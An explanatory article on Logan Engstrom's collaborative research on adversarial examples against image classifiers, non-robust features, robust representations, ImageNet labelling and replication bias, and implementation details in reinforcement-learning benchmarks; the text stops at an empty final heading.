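# What Logan Engstrom's work implies for understanding and trusting models

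## Who is Logan Engstrom, and what do his papers study?

Logan Engstrom is a machine-learning researcher whose papers, nearly all joint work, study why models with good test scores fail on slightly altered inputs, what those scores measure, and how training data determines a model's behaviour. He took his first degree in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and stayed for doctoral study under Aleksander Mądry, who leads a research project there on reliable machine learning. Engstrom describes himself as a final-year doctoral student with a Google fellowship on his homepage, which is undated but lists a paper from 2025. MIT CSAIL's *Logan Engstrom*, an entry in the directory of the university's computer science laboratory, still listed him as a graduate student in December 2025.

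His publications start in 2017, and *Logan Engstrom*, a page in a bibliographic database, counts at least 29 of them up to 2024. The early ones mostly concern adversarial examples: inputs that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. Andrew Ilyas, a friend from MIT who now works at Carnegie Mellon University, is a co-author on many. By July 2019 the two had published five papers together and had half a dozen more on the way, according to MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*

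From 2022, Engstrom's papers focus more on training data. A paper from that year introduced datamodels, simple functions that predict a trained model's output from the list of examples it learned from. The dblp bibliography *Logan Engstrom* lists a 2024 paper with Axel Feldmann and Mądry that uses datamodels to choose training data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) goes further and differentiates through the whole training process, for models of up to two billion parameters. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas but not Engstrom, try to improve the efficiency of a method that Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025. Engstrom's homepage still lists adversarial examples among his interests, along with reinforcement learning and faster training systems.

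### Whose findings, and whose views?

It is hard to credit any of this to Engstrom personally. Each of the six papers he selects for his homepage lists at least two equal contributors, and Ilyas and Mądry each appear on five of the six. It therefore makes sense to credit each finding to the team that published it.

There is little evidence of Engstrom's views on AI more broadly. *Logan Engstrom*, a short third-person profile from the MIT School of Engineering, mentions an interest in making machine learning more robust and in making AI "more human aligned", but does not explain the phrase. The closest explanation is in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics in the online journal Distill, which says "the focus of our work is human-alignment". There, the six authors mean whether a model relies on patterns that people can perceive. This is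 much narrower than the usual sense of AI alignment, which is getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The reply lists its authors alphabetically, so Engstrom's name coming first does not indicate that he wrote it.

On *Become a sponsor to Logan Engstrom*, a page for supporters of his open-source software, Engstrom briefly describes his focus as robust and reliable machine learning and the foundations of the field. His co-author Ilyas discussed their shared research at more length in a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Adversarial Examples and Data Modelling* (2024), but Ilyas's opinions can't be attributed to Engstrom. Engstrom appears to have made no fuller public statement on AI risk or governance, so any lesson for those subjects is an inference from the experiments, not a position he has taken.

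### How a classifier learns, and how an attack works

Most of the early experiments use image classifiers. A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. To train it, researchers pick a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. They then look for the parameters θ that make the total loss over the training examples small, where x is an image and y its correct label:

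min over θ of Σ loss(θ, x, y)

The standard method is gradient descent. For each parameter, a computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Afterwards, researchers measure accuracy on a test set of images not used in training, which reveals whether the model has only memorised its examples. But test images usually come from the same source as the training images. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial, Mądry and Kolter call this a limitation of the whole framework, because the score is the fraction of mistakes in testing, while the data a model is used on follow a different distribution.

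An attack on a classifier uses the same mathematics with the roles exchanged. The parameters now stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a change δ to one image that makes the loss as large as possible:

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, often called the perturbation budget. Without a budget the problem is trivial, because the attacker could simply replace a picture of a pig with a picture of an airliner. A common budget lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε. *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, a post on the Gradient Science blog, describes a typical case in which changes of at most 0.005, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, led a strong network to label a pig "airliner" with high confidence. Random changes of similar size do far less harm, so the failure depends on the direction of the change as well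 as its size.

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, puts the attack inside the training loop:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each step the computer first searches for a damaging change to the current training images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the damaged versions. If this works, the model is robust, meaning that its predictions hold up under the changes in Δ. This doesn't guarantee that they hold up under changes outside Δ, which matters because a pixel budget is only a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person". Two images with nearly equal pixels look alike, but images that look alike can have very different pixels. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a photograph turned by a few degrees, which a person barely notices even though the pixel values may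 change a great deal.

### The printed turtle

In 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that adversarial images mattered outside a computer. Several researchers had found that the images stop working after small changes of angle or scale, and one study had argued that self-driving cars would therefore be safe, because they view objects from many positions. Ilyas, then in his second year at MIT, did not believe this claim. According to MIT CSAIL's copy of the turtle article, he, Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin sat down in the student centre to design an experiment to refute it.

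*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called Expectation Over Transformation, which makes changes of viewpoint part of the optimisation. An ordinary attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong label for one fixed image, while this one raises the average across views that vary in angle, distance and lighting, with a penalty for visible difference from the original. For solid objects, the team changed only the surface colouring, not the shape. They also allowed for camera noise and the poor colour accuracy of 3D printers.

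They tested it in three stages against the same standard network, Inception v3, which labels about 78% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The first stage used 1,000 flat images. Averaged over random distortions, the network gave the attackers' label 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time, compared with 70% correct for the unaltered images under the same distortions. The second stage used 200 simulated solid objects. The average success rate was 83.4% and varied much more from object to object. In the third stage, the team printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave some other wrong answer in 16, and was right in 2. For a baseball with the target "espresso", the counts were 59, 31 and 10. The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing itself did not cause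 the errors.

After the target label "rifle", the network's most frequent answers for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster". So the altered surface did more than hide the turtle. It seems to have added something the network associates with guns in general, although no person looking at the photographs would see a gun.

The turtle is convincing proof that an altered object can fool a vision system from many viewpoints, contrary to the claim that changing viewpoints would cancel the effect. But it is weak evidence about how often such failures happen. The experiment used two printed objects and one network, and the attackers had full access to that network's internal calculations. People took the photographs while walking around the objects, so the views were not a random sample. A wider range of views also requires a larger alteration, and some of the alterations are plainly visible. Athalye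 and colleagues give no guarantee for views outside the range they optimised over.

### Ordinary rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues also tested how rotating and shifting images affects neural networks. Their results are probably more troubling for everyday reliability than the printed turtle, which needs an attacker, because rotations and shifts can easily happen without one. Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard had observed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. The MIT team measured the effect on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height.

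For the strictest test, they tried a grid of 775 combinations on each image and counted it as correct only if the network got all 775 right. They also tried a single random movement and the worst of ten.

| Accuracy of standard networks | Unaltered | One random movement | Worst of ten | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
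| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The last column is a harsh standard. Most images had only a few bad positions on the grid, and 30 degrees is not a tiny rotation. The column for one random movement is a better guide to ordinary use, because nobody chooses the movement. CIFAR-10 accuracy still drops there by more than 30 points. The "worst of ten" column requires only ten tries and no knowledge of the network's internals. To check whether accuracy fell because rotation cuts off a picture's corners, the team placed the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost. Accuracy on the grid stayed very low, at 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet.

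A model can seem fairly robust only because the attack used to test it is weak. Gradient-based search, which follows the slope of the loss, works very well for pixel changes but did badly for rotations and shifts, because the loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck. On CIFAR-10, it left the standard network with 62.7% accuracy, while testing a grid of rotations and shifts and using the worst one for each image reduced accuracy to 2.8%.

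The other concerns the budget. Networks adversarially trained against pixel changes gained almost no robustness to rotations and shifts. Such a network reached 6.0% accuracy on the grid for CIFAR-10 and 1.2% for MNIST, where the standard network reached 26.0%. When the team combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. At least in these experiments, robustness was specific to the set of changes a network had been trained against.

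Randomly rotating and shifting the training images, the obvious remedy, nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a lot on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the grid rose to 58.9%. On ImageNet it added less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. A low-compute form of adversarial training worked better. It tries ten random movements of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times the usual training time. The team combined this with a vote over several slightly moved copies of each test image, and worst-case accuracy rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

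These networks date from 2017, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current vision models, but the underlying difficulty has persisted. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Special* (2025), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who has broken many published defences, was still discussing how hard it is to defend neural networks against such attacks.

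## Do models use the same features as people, and can robust training bring them closer?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples arise because images contain patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns, and an attack works by reversing them. On this account, the network that labelled a printed turtle "rifle" was doing what its training rewarded, using information that people ignore. Before 2019, most researchers had treated adversarial examples as malfunctions caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

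Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, with y = +1 or y = −1, and that every feature has average 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

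E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but stops doing so reliably when an adversary can make small changes to the input. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts. The distinction depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes, which researchers usually choose because people barely notice them.

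### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which Engstrom co-wrote, describes a case simple enough to calculate. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the class label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak coordinates, say 10,000, each drawn at random with variance 1 and a mean of +0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class.

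One weak coordinate is nearly useless for predicting the label, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.87% of the time. Its mean is still ±0.03, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side.

Suppose an attacker can move every coordinate by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with the natural spread of 1. Shifting all the weak coordinates against the label moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03 (for y = +1), so its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong coordinate moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, and its sign is still right 95% of the time. After the rescaling that the definitions require, the average has a usefulness of about 0.95 and the strong coordinate 0.90. Under attack, these fall to −0.95 and 0.84.

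In this setting, a classifier can't be both highly accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if its error rate on ordinary inputs is e, its accuracy under attack is at most 19e, so a classifier that is 99% accurate gets at most 19% right under attack. To be more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, it has to follow the weak coordinates when they disagree with the strong one. An attacker can then cause errors in the 95% of cases where the strong coordinate is right by changing the weak ones to disagree with it.

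### Training on images that look mislabelled

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues had to show indirectly that non-robust features exist. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class, changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier predicted that class, and replaced the correct label with the target. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. A picture that is still obviously a dog might be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

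They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups of animals.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The new networks must have learned something from the alterations that also applies to unaltered photographs, even though the labels looked like nonsense.

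With random targets, altering an image towards "ship" might add a very faint trace of something visible, such as blue water, and a network could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this using ten simple features whose robustness can be proved. When trained on the random-target images, a linear classifier using only those features scored 23.5% on the normal test, so at least part of the 63.3% may come from robust features.

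The fixed-target design closes the loophole. It relabels each class as the next one on the list, so all the altered dogs are labeled "frog". A network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call normal dogs frogs and fail the test. The trained network still scored 43.7%, and it agreed with the shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images. Goh's ten features scored 6.8% with this design, which is below chance, and Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the result.

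Another experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, the team adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same activations in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained model. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The adjusted image was meant to carry only what the robust model used. Ordinary training on this "robustified" set gave 85.4% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images and 48.2% under a weak attack. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% and full adversarial training gave 82.5%. Changing the data alone therefore made the model more robust, but much less so than adversarial training did.

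### Features, bugs or both?

The journal Distill published several comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting points, still give the correct label. These attacks produced the target label 98.6% of the time on the intended network and 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one, where standard attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with the non-transferring examples, the new network classified 2.5% of normal images correctly. The alterations exploited quirks of the original network, so training on them did not help the new one classify normal images.

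Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data has no fragile pattern to learn. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple robust solution exists, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels became so fragile that changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its predictions on almost every test image.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features. Their thesis was that fixing bugs won't be enough, because some attacks exploit patterns that are useful on normal data. This is a fair defence of the experiments but a weaker one of the paper's title. They also argued that networks relied more on the non-robust features, citing the 43.7% against 16.2%. Which features a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack. When Nakkiran ran the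 fixed-target experiment with a standard attack that limits the change to each pixel, the network scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the visible features.

Nakkiran considered the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every dataset has some function that satisfies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried a stricter test, in which a truly useful feature should help under several training methods, not just training on labels. They added three methods that learn from images without labels. One matches different versions of the same picture, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy from a dataset restricted to robust or non-robust features by the accuracy from ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was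 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits the original claim, because models trained differently may not share those features. But the features are just as important for understanding a classifier that has learned them, because they still determine its predictions.

The most useful recent evidence comes from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which measures how common each kind of adversarial example is. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting points. They call an altered image an adversarial bug if it barely changes the copies' predictions. If the copies' predictions change as well, they infer that the attack has manipulated a feature of the data. On their loosest threshold,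 about 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network counted as bugs when each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. At 8/255, a common limit in research, only 0.2% did. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring examples built to be bugs restored the correct label about 86% of the time.

This largely settles the 2019 argument. Both kinds of attack exist, and the feature explanation accounts for nearly all successful attacks of ordinary strength on these networks. But the measure relies on separately trained copies learning the same features, which may not hold for every type of model.

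Crawford and colleagues also repeated the robustified-data experiment. Under attacks of size 8/255, the network trained on robustified images kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Li and colleagues had seen similar weakness and took this to mean that robust features alone can't make a model robust. But Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the new network still manipulated non-robust features, which had remained in the robustified images. A dataset can't determine which features a network will use, since a network can process the same image in many different ways.

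### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Researchers who study networks' internal workings often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates those that overlap with it.

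Interference is normally small, but an attacker can make it add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, nudging one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the target, but nudging all 100 adds 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack.

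Despite the title, this is compatible with much of the 2019 account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks learned something from the mislabelled images because attacks combine useful features that interfere with each other. The rare features could be understandable on their own, and the perturbation would look like noise only because it mixes so many. Nobody has shown that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability in real networks. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real model, so they could not measure how much of the model's vulnerability it explains.

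### Can an explanation be both meaningful and faithful?

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models depend on non-robust features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human ...". They use "faithful" to mean true to what the model does.

Some explanations highlight or draw the parts of a picture that were important to a model's prediction. If the prediction depends partly on a pattern people can't see, an explanation that shows only ears and a tail is incomplete. Methods that adjust the explanation until it looks natural can make this worse by removing evidence that the model uses such a pattern.

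People can understand a pattern without being able to perceive it, so the claim goes too far if it covers all explanations. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak coordinates relies entirely on non-robust features, yet one sentence can describe exactly what it does and how to break it. Nobody has such a short description of a real image network, but that is a practical difficulty and may not be permanent. If non-robust features come largely from superposition, separating the overlapping features could turn what looks like noise into something people can name.

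The experiments also show that non-robust features can be enough to classify images, but they do not measure how much any particular prediction depends on them. An explanation tool used on an ordinary classifier may therefore omit something, but what it shows is not necessarily false.

### What changes inside a robust model

Ilyas and colleagues propose changing how the model is trained, so that its predictions have fewer hidden reasons that need explaining. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) examined how adversarial training affects a network's representation, meaning the activations in the layer just before the output.

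In their first test, the team took two unrelated photographs and altered one until its representation matched the other's. This is easy with an ordinary network, and the altered photograph looks almost unchanged, so the network represents two pictures almost identically even though a person sees nothing in common between them. With a robust network, the altered photograph comes to resemble the one it is matching. This worked even when the team started from random noise, and for kinds of objects that were not in the training data. When the team limited how far the pixels could move, they couldn't get a close match in the robust network until the limit was much larger than the changes used in training, so the effect extends well beyond the small changes that adversarial training directly targets.

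The second test alters an image to make one number in the representation as large as possible, which shows what kind of pattern increases that number. With ordinary networks, the result tends to be a meaningless texture. Researchers had improved such pictures by adding rules about what natural images look like, but that makes it hard to tell whether a recognisable shape comes from the network or from the rules. The robust network produced recognisable patterns without such rules, and increasing the same number produced the same pattern from different starting images. The team could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph this way.

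Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed something similar when they mapped which pixels most affected the loss. The maps for robust networks followed edges and outlines, while those for ordinary networks looked like noise. Large attacks on robust networks also produced images that people could mistake for the wrong class.

These results are good evidence that robust training brings a model's features closer to human perception, but weaker evidence that it makes the model understandable. The evidence is mostly pictures that the researchers judged by eye, and neither paper tested whether people could use them to predict the model's mistakes. Finding a recognisable pattern for one of the network's internal numbers also doesn't explain how the network combines thousands of them.

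### The cost in accuracy

Robust networks do worse on normal images. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from Ilyas and colleagues, and those for the other two datasets come from Engstrom and colleagues' study of representations. The attack budgets differ between CIFAR-10 and the other two, so the results on attacked images are comparable only within a row.

| | Ordinary network, normal images | Robust network, normal images | Ordinary network, attacked | Robust network, attacked |
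|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 70.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 98.0% | 92.4% | 4.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 35.2% |

The 18-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet would rule out many uses. Crawford and colleagues' newer CIFAR-10 networks are still less accurate with adversarial training (87.8%) than with ordinary training (94.1%).

Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on the data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it must in an artificial example where the robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. When training data is scarce, adversarial training can improve accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on handwritten digits, though ordinary training did better once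 there was more data.

### Does robustness make models easier to interpret?

If superposition causes much of the vulnerability, robustness and interpretability should improve together, since overlapping features are also harder for researchers to separate. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition. In real image networks, they measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The more robust the image network, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activations from the same number of entries. Strong attacks also increased the number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to about 351.

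Better reconstruction suggests less overlap, but it doesn't show that the dictionary entries are easier for a person to understand. There may also be exceptions, since networks with plenty of spare capacity on a simple task can become robust by adding features, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025).

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work to the 2019 theory. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training discarded the 70 weak features and no others at each of the four levels of rarity tested. The design made this result likely, because the attack budget was several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take. Still, the result illustrates how robust models might plausibly become both simpler inside and less accurate, by giving up real information that an attacker could reverse.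 Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes real adversarially trained models meaningfully easier to interpret.

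## What does a benchmark score say about a model?

An ordinary classifier can score well by using patterns that people can't see, so its accuracy alone doesn't show what it has learned. Accuracy also depends on where the test images and their labels came from, and a comparison of two methods depends on everything else that differs between them. Engstrom and his co-authors studied these problems between 2018 and 2020. Some scores they examined made models look better than they were, and one well-known result made models look worse than they were.

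### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's creators entered each class name into image search engines and used that name as the proposed label for every image returned. Paid annotators then saw a grid of images next to one class name and ticked those containing such an object, ignoring anything else in the picture. They could reject the proposed label but not choose another, and they never saw the other 999 classes. Someone checking for one breed of terrier could easily accept a similar breed, because the task didn't show the 23 other terrier breeds in ImageNet.

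In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020), Engstrom and colleagues re-annotated 10,000 of the images. They collected about 14 possible labels for each image from its official label and the top five predictions of ten models, and annotators narrowed these to a handful. A new group of annotators then saw the remaining labels side by side, chose one for each object and identified the main object. The annotations showed objects from more than one class in 2,156 images. For 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the official label.

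Models still predicted the official label on those 650 images much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform too, and people consider the uniform the main object. A model can learn that uniforms are common in pictures with this label and use that to guess it. This raises the model's score but may not help outside ImageNet.

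Images with several objects can also make a score too low. Models were at least 10 points less accurate on them, but the gap almost vanished when the team counted the label of any object in the picture as correct.

There is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was nevertheless real. Annotators agreed more often with the predictions of more accurate models, and the increase was larger than could be explained by those models matching more of the official labels. Annotators accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as the official labels.

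Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, independently relabelled the test images and allowed several labels per image. Among the weaker half of the models they tested, a one-point gain on the original labels came with a 0.86-point gain on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Some of the later progress therefore came from learning patterns specific to the original labelling process. For the class "desktop computer", a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

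### Reliance on backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested how much classifiers depend on an object's background. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Models trained on backgrounds alone classified roughly 40–50% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

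To see whether ordinary models use this information, the team compared their accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with their accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both kinds of image involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy should mostly reflect the misleading background. Accuracy was 6–14 points lower on random backgrounds for models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13–22 points lower for models trained only on the nine classes. For 87.5% of objects, the team found a background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

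The 87.5% is a worst case, because someone has to search for a background that fools the model. The average effect of a misleading background is smaller. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with a new background from the same class and 76.3% with a random one, so only about 6 of the 20 points lost came from the background being misleading. More accurate models were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds also tended to fool them less. Training on random backgrounds reduced the dependence further but somewhat lowered accuracy on normal photographs.

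### A replication that made models look worse

Researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet test set for years, so the models might have been fitted to those images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by building a new test set, ImageNet-v2, in the same way as the original. The models' accuracy was 11–14 points lower on the new set. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally difficult by matching their selection frequency, the share of annotators who mark an image as containing the labelled object. Images with a high selection frequency tend to be easier for both models and people.

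*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that random noise in the matching had made the new set harder. Recht's team had about ten annotators check each image, so an unclear image could get eight ticks by chance. The new candidates came from the photo site Flickr and included many unclear images. ImageNet's images had already passed a filter, so fewer of their high scores were due to chance. Matching images by score therefore tended to pair a harder Flickr image with an easier ImageNet one.

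A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, n the number of annotators and k the number who tick it. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool, where Beta is a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, and Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet. Then

p_ImageNet(s) = p_pool(s) · s · (α + β)/α

To reproduce ImageNet's distribution, the researchers should keep each candidate with a probability proportional to s. But they only know k, so they use the ratio of how common k is in each source:

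p_ImageNet(k) / p_pool(k) = (k + α)/(n + α + β) · (α + β)/α

An image with true frequency s gets ns ticks on average. Putting ns in place of k and multiplying by p_pool(s) gives the distribution of the new test set:

p_new(s) = n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_pool(s)

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new set is 71% the intended distribution and 29% the lower-quality pool. An image that only 20% of people would tick gets in about 43% more often than it should. With 40 annotators, the pool's share falls to 9%, but no finite number of annotators brings it to zero.

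The original data could easily hide this problem, because the ticks that got an image into the set also counted as evidence that the image was clear. In that data, ImageNet-v2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency than ImageNet, 73% against 71%. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators look at each image, ImageNet-v2's average was lower, at 80.7% against 85.2%.

"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images were as clear as ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by their new selection frequencies (the share of annotators who said an image matched its label) cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies measured with forty annotators are still noisy, and correcting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. About eight of the 11.7 points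 therefore arose because the new images were harder.

The new annotators had better pay and stricter screening, which could have affected the measurements. But the bias also shows up in Recht's own data, where using five annotators per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting to the old test set, from other differences between the images, or from noise that the correction doesn't account for, such as some annotators ticking images more readily than others.

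There appears to be no published rebuttal. Beyer and colleagues accepted that the bias explained the drop, which slightly overstates the case because it left a few points unexplained. Checks on newer benchmarks can go wrong too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test of whether language models' scores change with the format of the questions. In one version of the test, the format changes never reached the prompts for TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, so the scores would have looked stable even if the model was sensitive to format.

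### Which part of an algorithm earns the score?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. One large adjustment can ruin what it has learned. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) prevents this by limiting how much the agent's action probabilities change in each update. Its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs less computation. PPO calculates the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips it to a narrow range around 1, so moving the ratio further brings no extra gain in training. PPO scored higher than TRPO on standard tests, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

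*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found nine other additions in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Some were minor details in the PPO paper, and others appeared only in the code. The team trained both algorithms with and without such additions on three simulated movement tasks, averaging each result over at least 80 agents.

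| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the first row and the last, and PPO does better on all three tasks. Without the additions, the two algorithms are about equal on Walker2d and fairly close on Hopper. TRPO is clearly better on Humanoid when both have the additions.

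The clipping also doesn't guarantee that the ratio ρ stays within the limit, although its description suggests it does. Each update starts with ρ = 1, where nothing is clipped, so the first step is the same as without clipping and can overshoot. In the experiments, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

PPO without clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as full PPO, but on Walker2d it scored 2867, and the 95% confidence intervals there don't overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes the two as indistinguishable. Engstrom and colleagues also searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO and for PPO without clipping, while full PPO kept its standard ones, so the comparison may favour the modified versions. The experiment is strong evidence that the additions matter a lot, but it doesn't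 show that clipping is useless. The same survey cites a 2021 study of 250,000 agents, in which three such implementation choices accounted for most of the variation in results.

A benchmark compares whole programs, so a higher score is evidence that one program works better, but it doesn't show whether its inventors are right about why. Finding the cause takes experiments that change one part at a time.

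### A defence that a longer attack broke

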